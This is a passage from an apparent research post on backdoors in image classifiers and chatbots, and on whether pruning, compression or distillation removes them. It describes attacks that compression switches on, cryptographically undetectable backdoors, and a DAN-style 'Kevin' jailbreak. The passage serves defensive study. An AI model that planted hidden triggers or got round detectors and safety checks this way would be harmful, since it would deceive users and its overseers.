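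The first deletions have no effect, because neither clean nor triggered inputs use those neurons. Later deletions disable the backdoor, and clean accuracy starts to fall only after that. The backdoors stopped working well once 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons had been removed. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't tell when this happens, so they have to use the drop in clean accuracy to decide when to stop. With that drop limited to 4%, attack success fell from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs.

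Liu and colleagues also showed that an attacker who expects pruning can make the backdoor share neurons with normal behaviour. On the face network, pruning removed this backdoor only after clean accuracy had fallen below 23%. On the speech network, reducing attack success to 13% now lowered accuracy by 55%.

One defence is to prune the network and then fine-tune it on clean, correctly labelled data. Pruning removes a backdoor that uses idle neurons. If the backdoor shares neurons with normal behaviour, those neurons are active on clean inputs, so fine-tuning can change them. The table gives attack success for both kinds of backdoor.

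| Network and attacker | No defence | Fine-tuning only | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, ordinary | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Faces, expects pruning | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech, ordinary | 77.0% | 43.5% | 2.0% |
| Speech, expects pruning | 78.0% | 52.0% | 0% |
| Traffic signs, ordinary | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |
| Traffic signs, expects pruning | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

Fine-pruning lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. Attack success rates were higher for traffic signs partly because any wrong answer counted as a success. Idle neurons don't fully explain the results, since fine-tuning alone removed the ordinary backdoor from the face network.

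Liu and colleagues had no strong guarantee against an attacker finding weights from which fine-tuning leads to a nearby solution that still contains the backdoor. To counter this, they suggested adding noise to the weights before fine-tuning, much as Lee, Foote and colleagues later did to remove hidden abilities from language models. They were also unsure whether the defence would work on networks of a different design, since all three networks they tested were convolutional with ReLU neurons.

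### Backdoors in unusually strong components

Fine-pruning needs clean data, which someone who downloads a finished model may not have. In *Clean and Compact*, Phan, Xiao and colleagues (2025) remove backdoors from image classifiers and shrink them without any original data. They split the weights of each layer into simple components, each with a singular value that measures its strength. They normalise these values by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation, and weaken every component with a normalised value above 4. For example, if the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 0.5, a singular value of 5 becomes 6, so the method weakens that component.

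The reasoning is that a trigger has to cause strong activity to override an image's real content. When Phan and colleagues weakened the strongest components, activity on triggered images fell towards the level on clean images, which hardly changed. This is compatible with the findings on idle neurons, because a neuron can be silent on clean images and very active when the trigger appears.

The method then deletes the components with the smallest singular values to shrink the network. Ordinary compression of this type includes only this second step, so it would presumably keep the strong components that a backdoor depends on.

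Across eight attacks on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the full method reduced the network to a quarter of its size and lowered average attack success from 95.5% to 2.1%, while average accuracy fell from 93.8% to 91.2%. When Phan and colleagues used two earlier pruning defences to halve the network, accuracy dropped in most cases to about 10%, no better than guessing among ten categories. Evidently, those defences can safely remove too few neurons to make a network much smaller.

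This method also uses distillation. Weakening the components reduces accuracy somewhat, so the repaired network (the student) learns from the original backdoored one (the teacher) on 5,120 synthetic images. Training the student only to copy the teacher restored the backdoor, so the researchers also altered some images to cause misclassification and trained the student to produce different outputs from the teacher's on them. Many of the altered images were classified under the attacker's label, so they could stand in for images with the unknown trigger. The next table shows the separate effects of the two steps on attack success, without compression.

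| Attack | No defence | Distillation step only | Weakening only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 98.0% | 96.7% | 14.3% | 4.5% |
| Blended | 99.7% | 85.0% | 10.8% | 2.6% |
| Input-aware | 99.6% | 99.9% | 1.5% | 0.9% |
| WaNet | 99.3% | 78.9% | 3.0% | 1.8% |

The third column is close to self-distillation into a student with the same weights, and the backdoor survived even with the added pressure to disagree. But the test is mild because the distillation step updates only the batch normalisation layers, which rescale the activity between other layers and hold few of the weights.

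Phan and colleagues also designed an attack that takes their defence into account, and it succeeded less than 4% of the time. Independent attackers might do better. All the experiments used fairly small image classifiers. On CIFAR-100, the method lowered average accuracy from 70.1% to 67.1%.

### Backdoors that compression switches on

Compression also produces an untested function, which an attacker can exploit. In *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts* (2021), Tian, Suya and colleagues built image classifiers with backdoors that worked only after compression. They used three network designs and two image datasets.

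Before compression, the classifiers were at most 1.5 percentage points less accurate on images with the trigger than on clean ones. Average attack success was 83% to 99.9% after quantisation to eight bits, depending on the design and the images, and 89% to 99% after pruning at a rate of 30%. Accuracy on clean images changed little in most cases, so checking only that accuracy would usually have missed the backdoor.

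Backdoor detectors also performed poorly on the uncompressed networks. At a threshold that wrongly flagged up to 10% of clean networks, one leading detector caught about 70% of networks with ordinary backdoors, but about 30% of those whose backdoor would activate only after pruning and about 40% of those whose backdoor would activate only after quantisation. These averages are rough because there were only five such networks for each combination of network design and image set.

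The attacks depended on how the victim compressed the network. The quantisation backdoors stayed inactive when Tian and colleagues used PyTorch's quantisation software for desktop processors instead of the version for mobile chips, which the attack was designed for. The pruning backdoors depended less on the method, and several still succeeded more than 70% of the time after an unrelated pruning method was used. The detectors reliably found the backdoors when run on the compressed network, although a strengthened attack evaded one of the two detectors both before and after pruning.

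Language models have the same weakness. Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Weights, More Problems*, made chatbots that seemed normal until a user pruned them with any of three methods available in vLLM, a popular program for running language models. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights. Wanda multiplies the size of each weight by the typical size of its input and removes the weights with the lowest scores. SparseGPT also adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for those it removes. The table shows how often the chatbots gave harmful answers to 300 harmful requests. The last column shows an unaltered chatbot for comparison.

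| Model | Altered, unpruned | Magnitude, 20% removed | SparseGPT, 50% removed | Wanda, 50% removed | Unaltered, Wanda, 50% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.3% | 95.7% | 86.7% | 93.0% | 22.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.0% | 92.3% | 36.0% | 92.3% | 16.3% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 3.0% | 94.3% | 89.3% | 80.7% | 3.7% |

Pruning itself was the trigger, so the prompts contained no secret phrase. Before pruning, the altered Llama model gave harmful answers to 2.0% of requests, against 7.3% for the original, so a user comparing the two might have preferred it. After pruning, some other versions refused up to 98.7% of harmless questions, and others inserted a brand name into up to 99.5% of their answers. Earlier work by members of the same team had shown that quantisation can also activate malicious behaviour.

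Further training on ordinary instructions did not remove the behaviour from a pruned Qwen model, but adding refusals of harmful requests to the training data nearly eliminated it within five steps. That remedy works only if the defender already knows what kind of behaviour to look for. Egashira and colleagues also tried using examples of refusals to choose which weights to prune. Harmful answers fell to at most 3.7% with SparseGPT but stayed at 87% or higher with Wanda.

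### Does pruning help a chatbot resist jailbreaks?

The best-known claim that compression can protect chatbots comes from Hasan, Rugina and Wang's *Pruning for Protection* (2024). They used Wanda to prune the attention layers of three 7-billion-parameter chatbots, without any further training. They then put 225 harmful tasks into ten jailbreak prompts. One was a DAN-style prompt that asked the model to play "Kevin", a forum user who ignores laws and ethics.

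Removing 20% of the attention weights from Llama 2 Chat raised its refusal rate by an average of 8.5%, but removing 30% made it easier to jailbreak than the unpruned version. Vicuna 1.3 also improved with moderate pruning. Mistral Instruct v0.2, the least safe of the three before pruning, didn't improve, so pruning seems to have strengthened refusals only where a model already had them.

Two smaller tests provide less support than they first appear to. When harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard collection, were put inside the same ten jailbreaks, refusals rose from 5,699 to 5,706 out of 5,720, so there was little room for improvement. The researchers also attacked each version of Llama with adversarial suffixes on ten requests. The attack succeeded on four requests against the original, none against the version with 30% pruning, and four against the version with 40% pruning. They report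 the result at 30% as statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.03, but a two-sided Fisher exact test, which suits such small samples, gives about 0.09.

Hasan and colleagues argue that the gain in jailbreak resistance did not come from lost ability. At 20% pruning, Llama's score on the general knowledge test MMLU fell only from 48.3% to 47.5%, and its accuracy on school maths problems from 19.7% to 18.2%. They also counted irrelevant or inadequate answers as successful jailbreaks, so a model that had merely become incoherent would have scored worse. In one example, the pruned model began its reply with "KEVIN:", following the jailbreak prompt, and then refused.

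They attribute the improvement to regularisation, and found that pruned models attended less to the jailbreak text and assigned a lower probability to its artificial language. This could mean that the models became better at recognising the harmful request inside a jailbreak prompt, or that they became slightly worse at following long role-play instructions. Multiple-choice questions and short maths problems hardly test how well a model follows such instructions, and they don't measure over-refusal.

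Newer chatbots show no such benefit on plain harmful requests. Egashira and colleagues pruned the unaltered versions of five models as a baseline for their attack. Each cell below gives the share of harmful answers and, in brackets, the model's average score on five tests of knowledge, reasoning, programming and maths.

| Model | Unpruned | Wanda, 20% removed | Wanda, 50% removed | Magnitude, 50% removed |
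|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.7% (71.2) | 9.3% (70.4) | 22.0% (57.0) | 5.7% (24.6) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.3% (67.3) | 6.7% (67.6) | 16.3% (44.8) | 4.7% (22.5) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.0% (70.3) | 0.0% (70.3) | 1.7% (62.3) | 0.3% (56.6) |
| Mistral-7B | 43.7% (58.2) | 43.3% (57.9) | 53.3% (47.2) | 33.3% (42.6) |
| OLMo-2-7B | 3.0% (63.3) | 2.3% (62.6) | 3.7% (51.5) | 4.0% (40.7) |

Removing 20% of the weights with Wanda made almost no difference. The largest change, for Qwen, was about five answers out of 300. Removing 50% made all five models less safe and less capable. Larger models were less affected. Harmful answers rose from 3.0% to 3.7% for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 4.0% to 6.7% for a 32-billion-parameter one.

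The only sizeable gains in safety are in the last column, and they reflect lost ability. After magnitude pruning, Qwen and Llama solved none of the maths problems, and Qwen also solved none of the programming problems. The judge counted only answers with explicitly prohibited content as harmful, so a model too damaged to write a usable answer would appear safe.

Harsher Wanda pruning, which removes two of every four consecutive weights in a pattern that some hardware can run faster, made the models worse at judging which requests to refuse. The rate of harmful answers rose in all five models, reaching 29% for Qwen and Llama and 70% for Mistral. All five also refused harmless instructions more often, with refusal rates rising from 0.1–2.5% to 1.8–6.9%. Greater caution alone would not explain both increases, since it should have reduced harmful answers.

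These requests had no jailbreak text around them, so the results don't rule out the effect that Hasan and colleagues found with wrapped prompts. But they suggest that the effect is specific to wrappers, or to the models of that time. Pruning can also do far more damage when someone carefully chooses which weights to remove. *Mask2Shield* (2026) treats removing a chatbot's "safety neurons" as an attack, and trains models to keep refusing without them.

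The evidence on quantised chatbots is less direct. *On Jailbreaking Quantized Language Models Through Fault Injection Attacks* (2025) found 8-bit models harder than 16-bit ones to jailbreak by tampering with their stored weights, and 4-bit models easier than 8-bit ones, but that is a different threat from a jailbreak prompt. Egashira and colleagues quantised one of their altered models to four bits after pruning had activated its harmful behaviour. The behaviour remained in both pruned versions. The rate of harmful answers fell from 76.7% to 69.3% after Wanda pruning and rose from 50.7% to 64.7% after SparseGPT pruning.

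### What compression and self-distillation guarantee

Quantisation comes with a guarantee about the weights. If a layer's weights range from −0.5 to 0.5, eight bits give steps of 1/256, and rounding moves each weight by at most half a step, or about 0.002. With four bits the limit is about 0.031. For a neuron with inputs x₁, x₂ and so on, and a step of size s, the weighted sum therefore changes by at most

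(s/2) Σ |xᵢ|

This bound holds for every input, including one that contains a trigger, so fine rounding gives no particular reason to expect a backdoor to disappear. The bound is also too loose to guarantee that a model stays safe. With 1,000 inputs of size 1 and eight-bit weights, the sum could change by almost 2. Random rounding errors would mostly cancel and leave a change of about 0.04, but an attacker who chooses the weights could choose them so that the errors add up. The errors can also grow as they pass through later layers.

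Pruning a neuron that stays at zero on a set of test inputs cannot change the network's answers to those inputs. Self-distillation aims at something similar, since a student that reaches zero loss matches its teacher on every training prompt. However, a student that starts with its teacher's weights and gets no gradient does not change at all, so it keeps any backdoor. Pruning can still change the network's answers to other inputs. It can therefore disable a trigger that the defender has never seen, but it can also remove neurons that were suppressing a harmful behaviour.

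The simplification theorem behind research_prime_space's preference for self-distillation doesn't cover chatbots. Compression simplifies a network in a different sense, by leaving fewer weights or fewer bits to store. This doesn't limit how abruptly the network's answers can change when a trigger appears, and a small network can still have room for a backdoor. In the *Fine-Pruning* experiments, the attacker who expected pruning fitted both normal and planted behaviour into 3% to 15% of the neurons in the last convolutional layer of the traffic sign and speech networks.

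## Can distillation remove a backdoor nobody can detect?

The compression attacks and common-word triggers evaded the tests researchers tried, but a better test might have caught them. The "undetectable trojans" in scasper's second question are meant to evade every efficient test. Goldwasser and colleagues constructed two main kinds. One responds to a digital signature hidden in the input, and there is a good argument that a fresh student would not inherit it. The other is hidden in the random numbers used to build the network, and the theory does not settle whether a student would inherit it.

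### What "undetectable" means

Goldwasser and colleagues define a backdoor as a pair of algorithms. The attacker runs Backdoor instead of honest training, and it produces a classifier h̃ and a secret key. Activate takes an input x and the key, and returns a slightly altered input x′. For a classifier that answers +1 or −1, they require

‖x − x′‖ ≤ γ and h̃(x′) = −h̃(x)

where γ limits the size of the change.

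Undetectability compares h̃ with an honestly trained classifier h. It covers every efficient test, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, a security parameter comparable to the length of a cryptographic key. If Pr[A(h) = 1] is the probability that a test A flags a classifier h, the difference

|Pr[A(h̃) = 1] − Pr[A(h) = 1]|

has to be negligible for every efficient test. That means it shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other power of 1/n as n grows. A test that flags every model catches all the backdoored ones, but the difference is zero because it flags all the clean ones too.

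The strength of this guarantee depends on the test's access to the model. Black-box undetectability covers tests that use only the model's inputs and outputs, while white-box undetectability also covers tests that use all its weights. Neither version directly settles whether retraining removes the backdoor, since a defender can change a model without knowing what is wrong with it.

### A backdoor that checks for a signature

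A digital signature scheme has two keys. The owner of the private signing key can sign any message, and anyone with the public verification key can check the signature. No efficient procedure can produce a valid signature on a new message without the signing key, even given many signed messages.

Goldwasser and colleagues use such a scheme to add a backdoor to any classifier h. They treat part of the input as a message w, one bit y as the answer the attacker wants, and some other bits σ as space for a signature. The backdoored classifier is

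h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y if σ is a valid signature of (w, y), and h(w, y, σ) otherwise.

The attacker sets y, signs the message and writes the signature into the input. This changes at most n + 1 bits, where n is the length of a signature in bits. On every other input, the backdoored classifier gives the same output as the original.

This backdoor is undetectable only in the black-box sense. Someone who examines the weights may well find the part of the network that verifies signatures, and so learn that the model has a backdoor. But they couldn't use it, because the network contains only the verification key. Even with all the weights, no efficient procedure can find an input on which h̃ and h differ. The proof assumes only that strong signature schemes exist, which they do if there are one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse).

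### Why a fresh student should lose it

research_prime_space expected distillation to make no difference here, on the grounds that distilling the backdoored model amounts to distilling the original. For a fresh student, that premise supports the opposite conclusion, because the student should then be as free of the backdoor as a student of the original would be.

Suppose a defender has an efficient procedure that chooses prompts, records the teacher's answers and trains a fresh student on them. Suppose also that all its random choices, including the student's starting weights and the order of the data, are fixed in advance. If the procedure runs once with h as the teacher and once with h̃, the two students end up with exactly the same weights unless the teachers answer some prompt differently. Such a prompt would have to contain a valid signature, so the procedure would have forged one without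 the signing key. The probability of an efficient procedure doing this is negligible.

The student of h contains no information about the attacker's key, which the attacker could have generated after h was finished. The key therefore gives the attacker no more control over the student than a key drawn at random after the student's training. The student lacks the planted mechanism, though an altered input might still occasionally change its answer, as any small change might.

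A simpler version of the construction gives a sense of the numbers. Instead of verifying a signature, the network divides the input values into n groups and checks whether the count of non-negative values in each group is odd or even, as a secret list requires. Any given input passes all n checks with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so N prompts chosen without reading the weights include one that passes with probability at most

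N × 2⁻ⁿ

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest n = 2048 as an example. With a trillion prompts, the bound is then below 10⁻⁶⁰⁰. Even with n = 64, it is about one in 18 million.

The argument also applies to students that learn from the teacher's probabilities, if the teacher returns the original model's entire output on unsigned inputs. A signature check changes the output only when the whole signature is valid, so partial matches have no effect that could accumulate, as they can with a common-word trigger.

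### Conditions on the argument

The argument assumes that the student learns only from the teacher's outputs and that the prompts come from somebody without the signing key. If the student also has to match the teacher's internal activity, the two imaginary runs differ, because the backdoored network contains extra neurons. If the defender takes prompts from real users' requests, they could include some that the attacker has signed, and the argument would no longer apply. Even then, learning to verify signatures from a few examples is probably much harder than learning to recognise a phrase.

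The argument holds only if the student's starting weights do not depend on the attacker's key. Random weights meet this condition, and so do the weights of a separate, existing model that the attacker had no part in.

The main limitation is that the student is only as good as a student of h would be, so it keeps any jailbreaks or ordinary adversarial examples it would have picked up from h. The attacker also chooses h. Since the construction works on any classifier, an attacker who expects distillation could start with one that already has an ordinary backdoor that passes to students, then add the signature check. Distillation would remove the signature check but keep the other backdoor.

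Distillation would also be difficult in practice for the bank in the loan example. The bank hired an outside company because it lacked the computing power or expertise to train a classifier itself, and distillation requires some of both. But distillation does not require correct labels, so a bank with many old applications and no record of which loans were good could still use the company's classifier to label them. The student might be less accurate than its teacher.

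### Why a same-weights student keeps it

A student that starts with the backdoored network's weights and trains on that network's outputs keeps the signature check, as it would any other backdoor. With this backdoor, even training on correct labels may not remove it. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the signature check gives the same negative result on every unsigned input. If the check ends in a ReLU or a threshold unit, it gets no gradient, like the idle neurons in image classifiers, so the rest of the network can learn normally while the check remains intact.

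They argue this informally for the signature construction, but they prove a more general result about a rewritten network. Take any network that outputs 0 or 1, make three copies of it, and add a final unit that takes a majority vote:

output 1 if v₁ + v₂ + v₃ ≥ 3/2, and 0 otherwise

where v₁, v₂ and v₃ are the copies' answers. The new network computes the same function as the original, is about three times as large and has one extra layer.

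The gradient measures the effect of changing each weight on its own. Changing a weight in one copy can alter only that copy's vote, and the other two outvote it. Small changes to the final unit make no difference either, because the three votes always add up to 0 or 3. Every derivative is zero on every input, so gradient descent never changes the network, whatever loss the defender computes from its outputs. The backdoor would survive even if the defender obtained some signed inputs and tried to train the model to ignore the signatures.

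The theorem is less alarming in practice than it sounds. It covers only losses that depend on the network's outputs, so the proof doesn't apply to weight decay, which acts directly on the weights. The construction also protects against changes to only one weight at a time, so adding noise to all the weights could damage two copies at once. A defender would also notice a problem, because the network would not learn from any training data. The informal argument about the plain signature check is more worrying, because that model would respond normally to fine-tuning.

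Pruning might remove a backdoor that survives self-distillation. A neuron that outputs zero unless the signature is valid is inactive on every input the defender can produce, so pruning the least active neurons would delete it. An attacker could prevent this by reversing the signal, so that the neuron is inactive only when the signature is valid. Damaging the weights and then repairing the model by distillation might also work. Verifying a signature takes a long chain of exact steps, and ordinary prompts would not train the student to rebuild a broken chain. However, an attacker could design a check that tolerates some damage. Goldwasser and colleagues do not test either defence.

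### A backdoor hidden in random numbers

The white-box construction applies to a small network with one hidden layer, which classifies an input x by

h(x) = sign Σ wᵢ cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ))

where ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ is the sum of the input values weighted by the numbers in gᵢ. In honest training, the developer draws each gᵢ from a normal distribution and each bᵢ uniformly between 0 and 1, then leaves them fixed. Training adjusts only the output weights wᵢ. Goldwasser and colleagues show that an attacker can plant a backdoor by tampering with nothing but the random draws.

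The attacker picks a secret vector, the key, and draws each gᵢ so that ⟨gᵢ, key⟩ is very close to a whole number plus one half. To activate the backdoor, the attacker adds the key to the input. If ⟨g, key⟩ = k + ½ for a whole number k, then

cos(2π(⟨g, x + key⟩ + b)) = cos(2π(⟨g, x⟩ + b) + (2k + 1)π) = −cos(2π(⟨g, x⟩ + b))

For example, suppose ⟨g, x⟩ + b is 0.1, which gives a cosine of 0.81. If ⟨g, key⟩ is 2.5, adding the key raises the total to 2.6, and the cosine becomes −0.81. The same happens to every term, so the sum changes sign and the classifier reverses its answer. When the input is large, the key changes only a small fraction of its values.

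Telling these tampered draws from honest ones is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), such as estimating the shortest distance between any two points in the grid. Cryptographers believe these problems are hard even for quantum computers, and newer encryption standards rely on this. If they are right, no efficient test can find the backdoor, even with access to all the weights and training data. Proof that the company ran the correct training program on the correct data would not help the bank unless it also covered the source of the random numbers.

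### Why the argument stops here

The argument about fresh students does not carry over to the random-features backdoor, even though white-box undetectability sounds stronger. That argument depends on a clean counterpart that gives the same answer on every input the defender can find, which the signature backdoor has and the random-features backdoor lacks. The random-features guarantee compares a population of models with honest draws to one with tampered draws, and a model from each can give different answers to many ordinary inputs.

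If a backdoor is undetectable in the teacher, no efficient test without the key can tell students of backdoored teachers from students of clean ones. Otherwise, a defender could detect a backdoored teacher by distilling it and testing the student. But checking whether a student still has the backdoor requires adding the key to its inputs and seeing whether its answers reverse. The defender can't do this without the key, so the theorem allows students that keep the backdoor and look clean in every other way.

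Whether distillation removes the backdoor probably depends on how the student is built. A same-weights student that retrains only its output weights keeps the backdoor, because adding the key reverses every term in the sum whatever the wᵢ are. This holds if the total is not too close to zero, which the original proof also assumes. If the hidden layer changes too, the outcome is uncertain, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether such backdoors can survive gradient descent. A fresh student with honest random draws would reverse its answers only if it had learned the teacher's function accurately on inputs shifted by the key, which ordinary training data would rarely include. It seems likely to lose the backdoor, but this is a guess about how students generalise and has no cryptographic proof.

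Anyone who sees an input before and after this backdoor is activated can subtract one from the other to get the key, and could then train the model to ignore it. The key may also give the attacker little extra power. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, report that somebody without the key can efficiently find adversarial examples at least as strong as those the key provides. Removing the backdoor would therefore not make the classifier robust.

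### Backdoors that no amount of computing can find

Bogdanov and colleagues designed a backdoor for deeper networks that gives its owner a large advantage. It remains hidden even from a test with unlimited computing power, although the probability of detection isn't negligible. The backdoor requires that the network's first layer be a fixed random matrix A that compresses n input values into m, that the later layers neither magnify nor shrink differences too much, and that the inputs be whole numbers within a fixed range.

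The attacker generates A together with a key z for which Az is almost zero. Any input x then gives nearly the same result as x + z, because

A(x + z) = Ax + Az ≈ Ax

The key lets an attacker make the network treat two different inputs as almost the same, which could cause false matches or missed detections in a security system. It doesn't let the attacker choose the network's answer. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the key can efficiently find a pair of inputs with outputs anywhere near as close. The attacker's advantage grows exponentially with the compression ratio n/m.

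No test can distinguish the backdoored models from honest ones with an advantage greater than roughly √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. This limit is about 10% if the first layer compresses its input 100-fold, and about 1% if the compression is 10,000-fold. The guarantee applies to every test, but the limit is fairly loose, since a negligible advantage would be far smaller than either figure.

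A same-weights student that leaves the first layer fixed will almost certainly keep this backdoor. Its later layers receive nearly the same numbers for x and x + z, so they would have to become extremely sensitive to tell the two apart. A fresh student has its own first layer, for which z has no special meaning, but again there is no proof that it loses the backdoor. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that an honest developer could use the key to prove who trained a model, by showing that the inputs 0 and z give almost identical outputs. If distillation into a fresh student removes the backdoor, it also removes this proof of ownership.

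The experiments include a proof of concept on small pictures of clothing and a test of how hard it is to find such pairs without the key. They concern the strength of the attack and don't show whether retraining removes the backdoor.

### A hidden direction in a trained image classifier

Image classifiers usually start from pretrained weights, a case the earlier white-box proofs did not cover. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) add a backdoor to such a model by changing only its final, fully connected layers. They choose a secret direction that involves just a few of a layer's inputs, strengthen the network's response along it, and hide the change with random noise. Adding a faint pattern to an image then pushes the network's internal activity in that direction, which moves its prediction towards the attacker's chosen label.

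They prove that no efficient test can reliably distinguish the backdoored model from a reference model with the same noise and no backdoor. The proof assumes the hardness of sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA), here the problem of detecting slightly increased variation along an unknown direction that involves few coordinates. The guarantee is weaker than the one for signatures because a test's advantage must approach zero as the layers get wider but need not become negligible in the cryptographic sense.

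Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, question whether the reference model is the right comparison, arguing that honest training does not produce weights with this noise added. Choudhary and colleagues had already argued that the reference only needs to behave like the clean model, since a sound detector should then pass it. That is a fair answer for a detector that must never reject a clean model, but a website that hosts models might accept some wrongful rejections. If it could recognise the noise, it could reject every model that contained it while rejecting few honestly trained ones.

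The experiments also show a gap in accuracy that, according to the theorem, should disappear as layers grow without limit. On CIFAR-10, the reference ResNet-18 classified 86.8% of clean images correctly, and the backdoored one only 78.3%. On SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, the figures were 94.3% and 85.2%. A defender who knew what accuracy to expect could often tell these models apart with an ordinary accuracy test. The measurements don't contradict the theorem, since it only describes the limit, but it is evidently of little use for predicting how networks of this size behave. A vision transformer had a much smaller gap of 0.2 percentage points on CIFAR-10.

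Three existing detectors did poorly. Their advantage, the share of backdoored models they flagged minus the share of reference models they flagged, averaged 0.12 in absolute value. A perfect detector would score 1. Each combination of network and dataset had only ten models of each type, so small differences mean little.

Choudhary and colleagues then fine-tuned the fully connected layers for 20 passes through about 390 to 730 clean, labelled images. The table shows attack success before and after.

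| Network | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | GTSRB (traffic signs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 99.5% → over 99% | 75.5% → 71.1% | 75.0% → 4.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 93.5% → 40.3% | 80.4% → 3.1% | 60.8% → 21.9% |
| Vision transformer | 99.6% → over 99% | 95.5% → 63.6% | 70.8% → 56.2% |

A provably undetectable backdoor evidently isn't always permanent, since fine-tuning almost eliminated it in two of the nine cases. But a defender couldn't tell which two. Accuracy on clean images recovered quickly even where the backdoor survived, so the model would have seemed repaired. Self-distillation with the same weights would probably work less well than fine-tuning, because it replaces the correct labels with the backdoored model's own answers.

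The main experiments did not include distillation. The argument about fresh students doesn't settle what distillation would do either, because it applies only if the teacher gives the same answers as a clean one. The backdoored ResNet-18 was wrong on many ordinary images that the clean one got right, so their students would differ. The backdoored model's student might copy those mistakes without learning anything about the trigger, but that would need testing. A test should include a student of the clean model as a control, because the trigger pattern worked on some models that had no backdoor. On the small convolutional network trained on SVHN, it produced the attacker's label for 28.6% of images.

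### Strengthening a weakness that is already there

Eggen and colleagues use the direction that separates one category from another, which every classifier has to represent internally, rather than a random direction. They strengthen the network's response along it, then search for a small change to the image that pushes its representation in that direction. The finished model has the same architecture as the original and differs only in the output layer.

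They conjecture that nobody can detect this in practice because natural variation among trained networks hides the change, but they don't prove it. The proof for random networks relies on a random key and a known distribution of weights without the backdoor. Here the key comes from the data, so a determined defender could estimate it, and nobody has an exact description of the weights that ordinary training produces.

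Across 16 tests on ResNet-18 and a vision transformer, the trigger succeeded on 85% to 100% of images in the backdoored models and 0% to 96% in the clean ones. When the trigger was meant to make the vision transformer classify cars as trucks, the backdoor raised the success rate only from 91% to 95%. For one pair of blood cell types, it raised the rate from 0% to 89%. The attack therefore ranges from a real backdoor to a slight improvement on an ordinary adversarial example. Accuracy on images without the trigger fell by up to 9 percentage points on ResNet-18 and up to 3 on the vision transformer.

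Eggen and colleagues tested pruning, fine-tuning, both together, limits on the size of the weights, random noise in the weights, and two methods that try to reconstruct the trigger. They conclude that none neutralised the backdoor without making the model unusable. Most of their results support this, but the conclusion is somewhat too strong for a few. In one test on the vision transformer, pruning reduced attack success from 98% to 44%, compared with 25% on the clean model. In a test on ResNet-18, limiting the size of the weights reduced attack success from 88% to 35%, close to the clean model's 27%. Neural Cleanse, one of the trigger-reconstruction methods, failed in all 16 tests.

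Fine-tuning lasted only five passes through the data. The researchers accept that enough fine-tuning would remove the backdoor, because it would eventually amount to retraining the model. They did not test distillation in their main experiments, and their threat model largely excludes training a new student from scratch. They assume the customer lacks the computing power, expertise or data to train a clean model, and such a customer would probably struggle to train a student too.

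A customer who could would probably succeed only in part. Nothing would train a fresh student to reproduce the exaggerated response in the output layer unless that response showed in the teacher's ordinary answers. But the student would still have to learn the difference between cars and trucks, and an attacker could look for a new pattern that exploits the student's own version of that direction.

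### Language models

These experiments all used image classifiers, but Eggen and colleagues describe similar work by Draguns and others on transformer language models. No efficient attacker can trigger the backdoors in those models without the secret, even with access to the weights. Inspecting the weights may still reveal that something is there, so the backdoors are not fully undetectable. For distillation, the difficulty of triggering the backdoor matters more. If the model matches a clean one on every prompt a defender can produce, the argument for the signature backdoor applies, and a student with independent starting weights should not acquire the backdoor.

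Kalavasis and others went further and used indistinguishability obfuscation, which makes a program's internal workings unreadable, to hide backdoors in language models even from tests with access to the weights. Bogdanov and colleagues consider this far from practical, partly because the models without backdoors used for comparison must also contain obfuscated circuits. A developer who received either kind of model would have good reason to ask why it was built that way.

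## Removing a backdoor without finding it: what has been proved

The cryptographic argument for fresh students works only if the backdoored model agrees with a clean one on every input the defender can find. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, drop that condition and prove stronger guarantees for much simpler models. Their methods remove a backdoor without looking for it, but the proofs require the correct answers to follow a pattern that lets the defender work out the answer to one input from the model's answers to others.

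### What counts as removal

Their definition of a backdoor is very broad. Many functions have a low error rate on a given task, and the attacker can choose any of them, f̃, for any reason. The defender has f̃ and a supply of correctly labelled examples, and uses them to produce a new function g. The procedure is a secure mitigation if two things hold whenever the error rate of f̃ is at most ε₀:

- The error rate of g is at most ε₁, except with negligible probability.
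- g follows almost the same probability distribution as a "canonical" function, which depends on the task but not on f̃.

The strictest version defines "almost the same" as having negligible total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. The defender then gets essentially the same g whether the supplier is malicious or honest. g may still make mistakes, but the attacker cannot influence which inputs it gets wrong.

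The defender doesn't need to trust the supplier, because a sample of labelled examples is enough to check the error rate of f̃. Security rests on assumptions about the task, namely that the attacker does not control the true labels and that these labels have a suitable structure. The procedure is worth using only if it takes fewer resources than training a new model, since otherwise the defender could throw f̃ away and train a new one.

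A global mitigation produces the whole of g, while a local mitigation produces only g's output on a single input, which can take much less computation.

### Correcting one answer at a time

Suppose that each input is a list of bits, and that the correct answer f(x) is 1 if certain positions contain an odd number of 1s and 0 otherwise. This function is linear in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. For any other list of bits r,

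f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)

For example, if the positions that matter are the first and third, x is 1011 and r is 0110, then x + r is 1101. Both f(x + r) and f(r) are 1, so their difference is 0. This matches f(x), which is 0 because x has a 1 in both positions.

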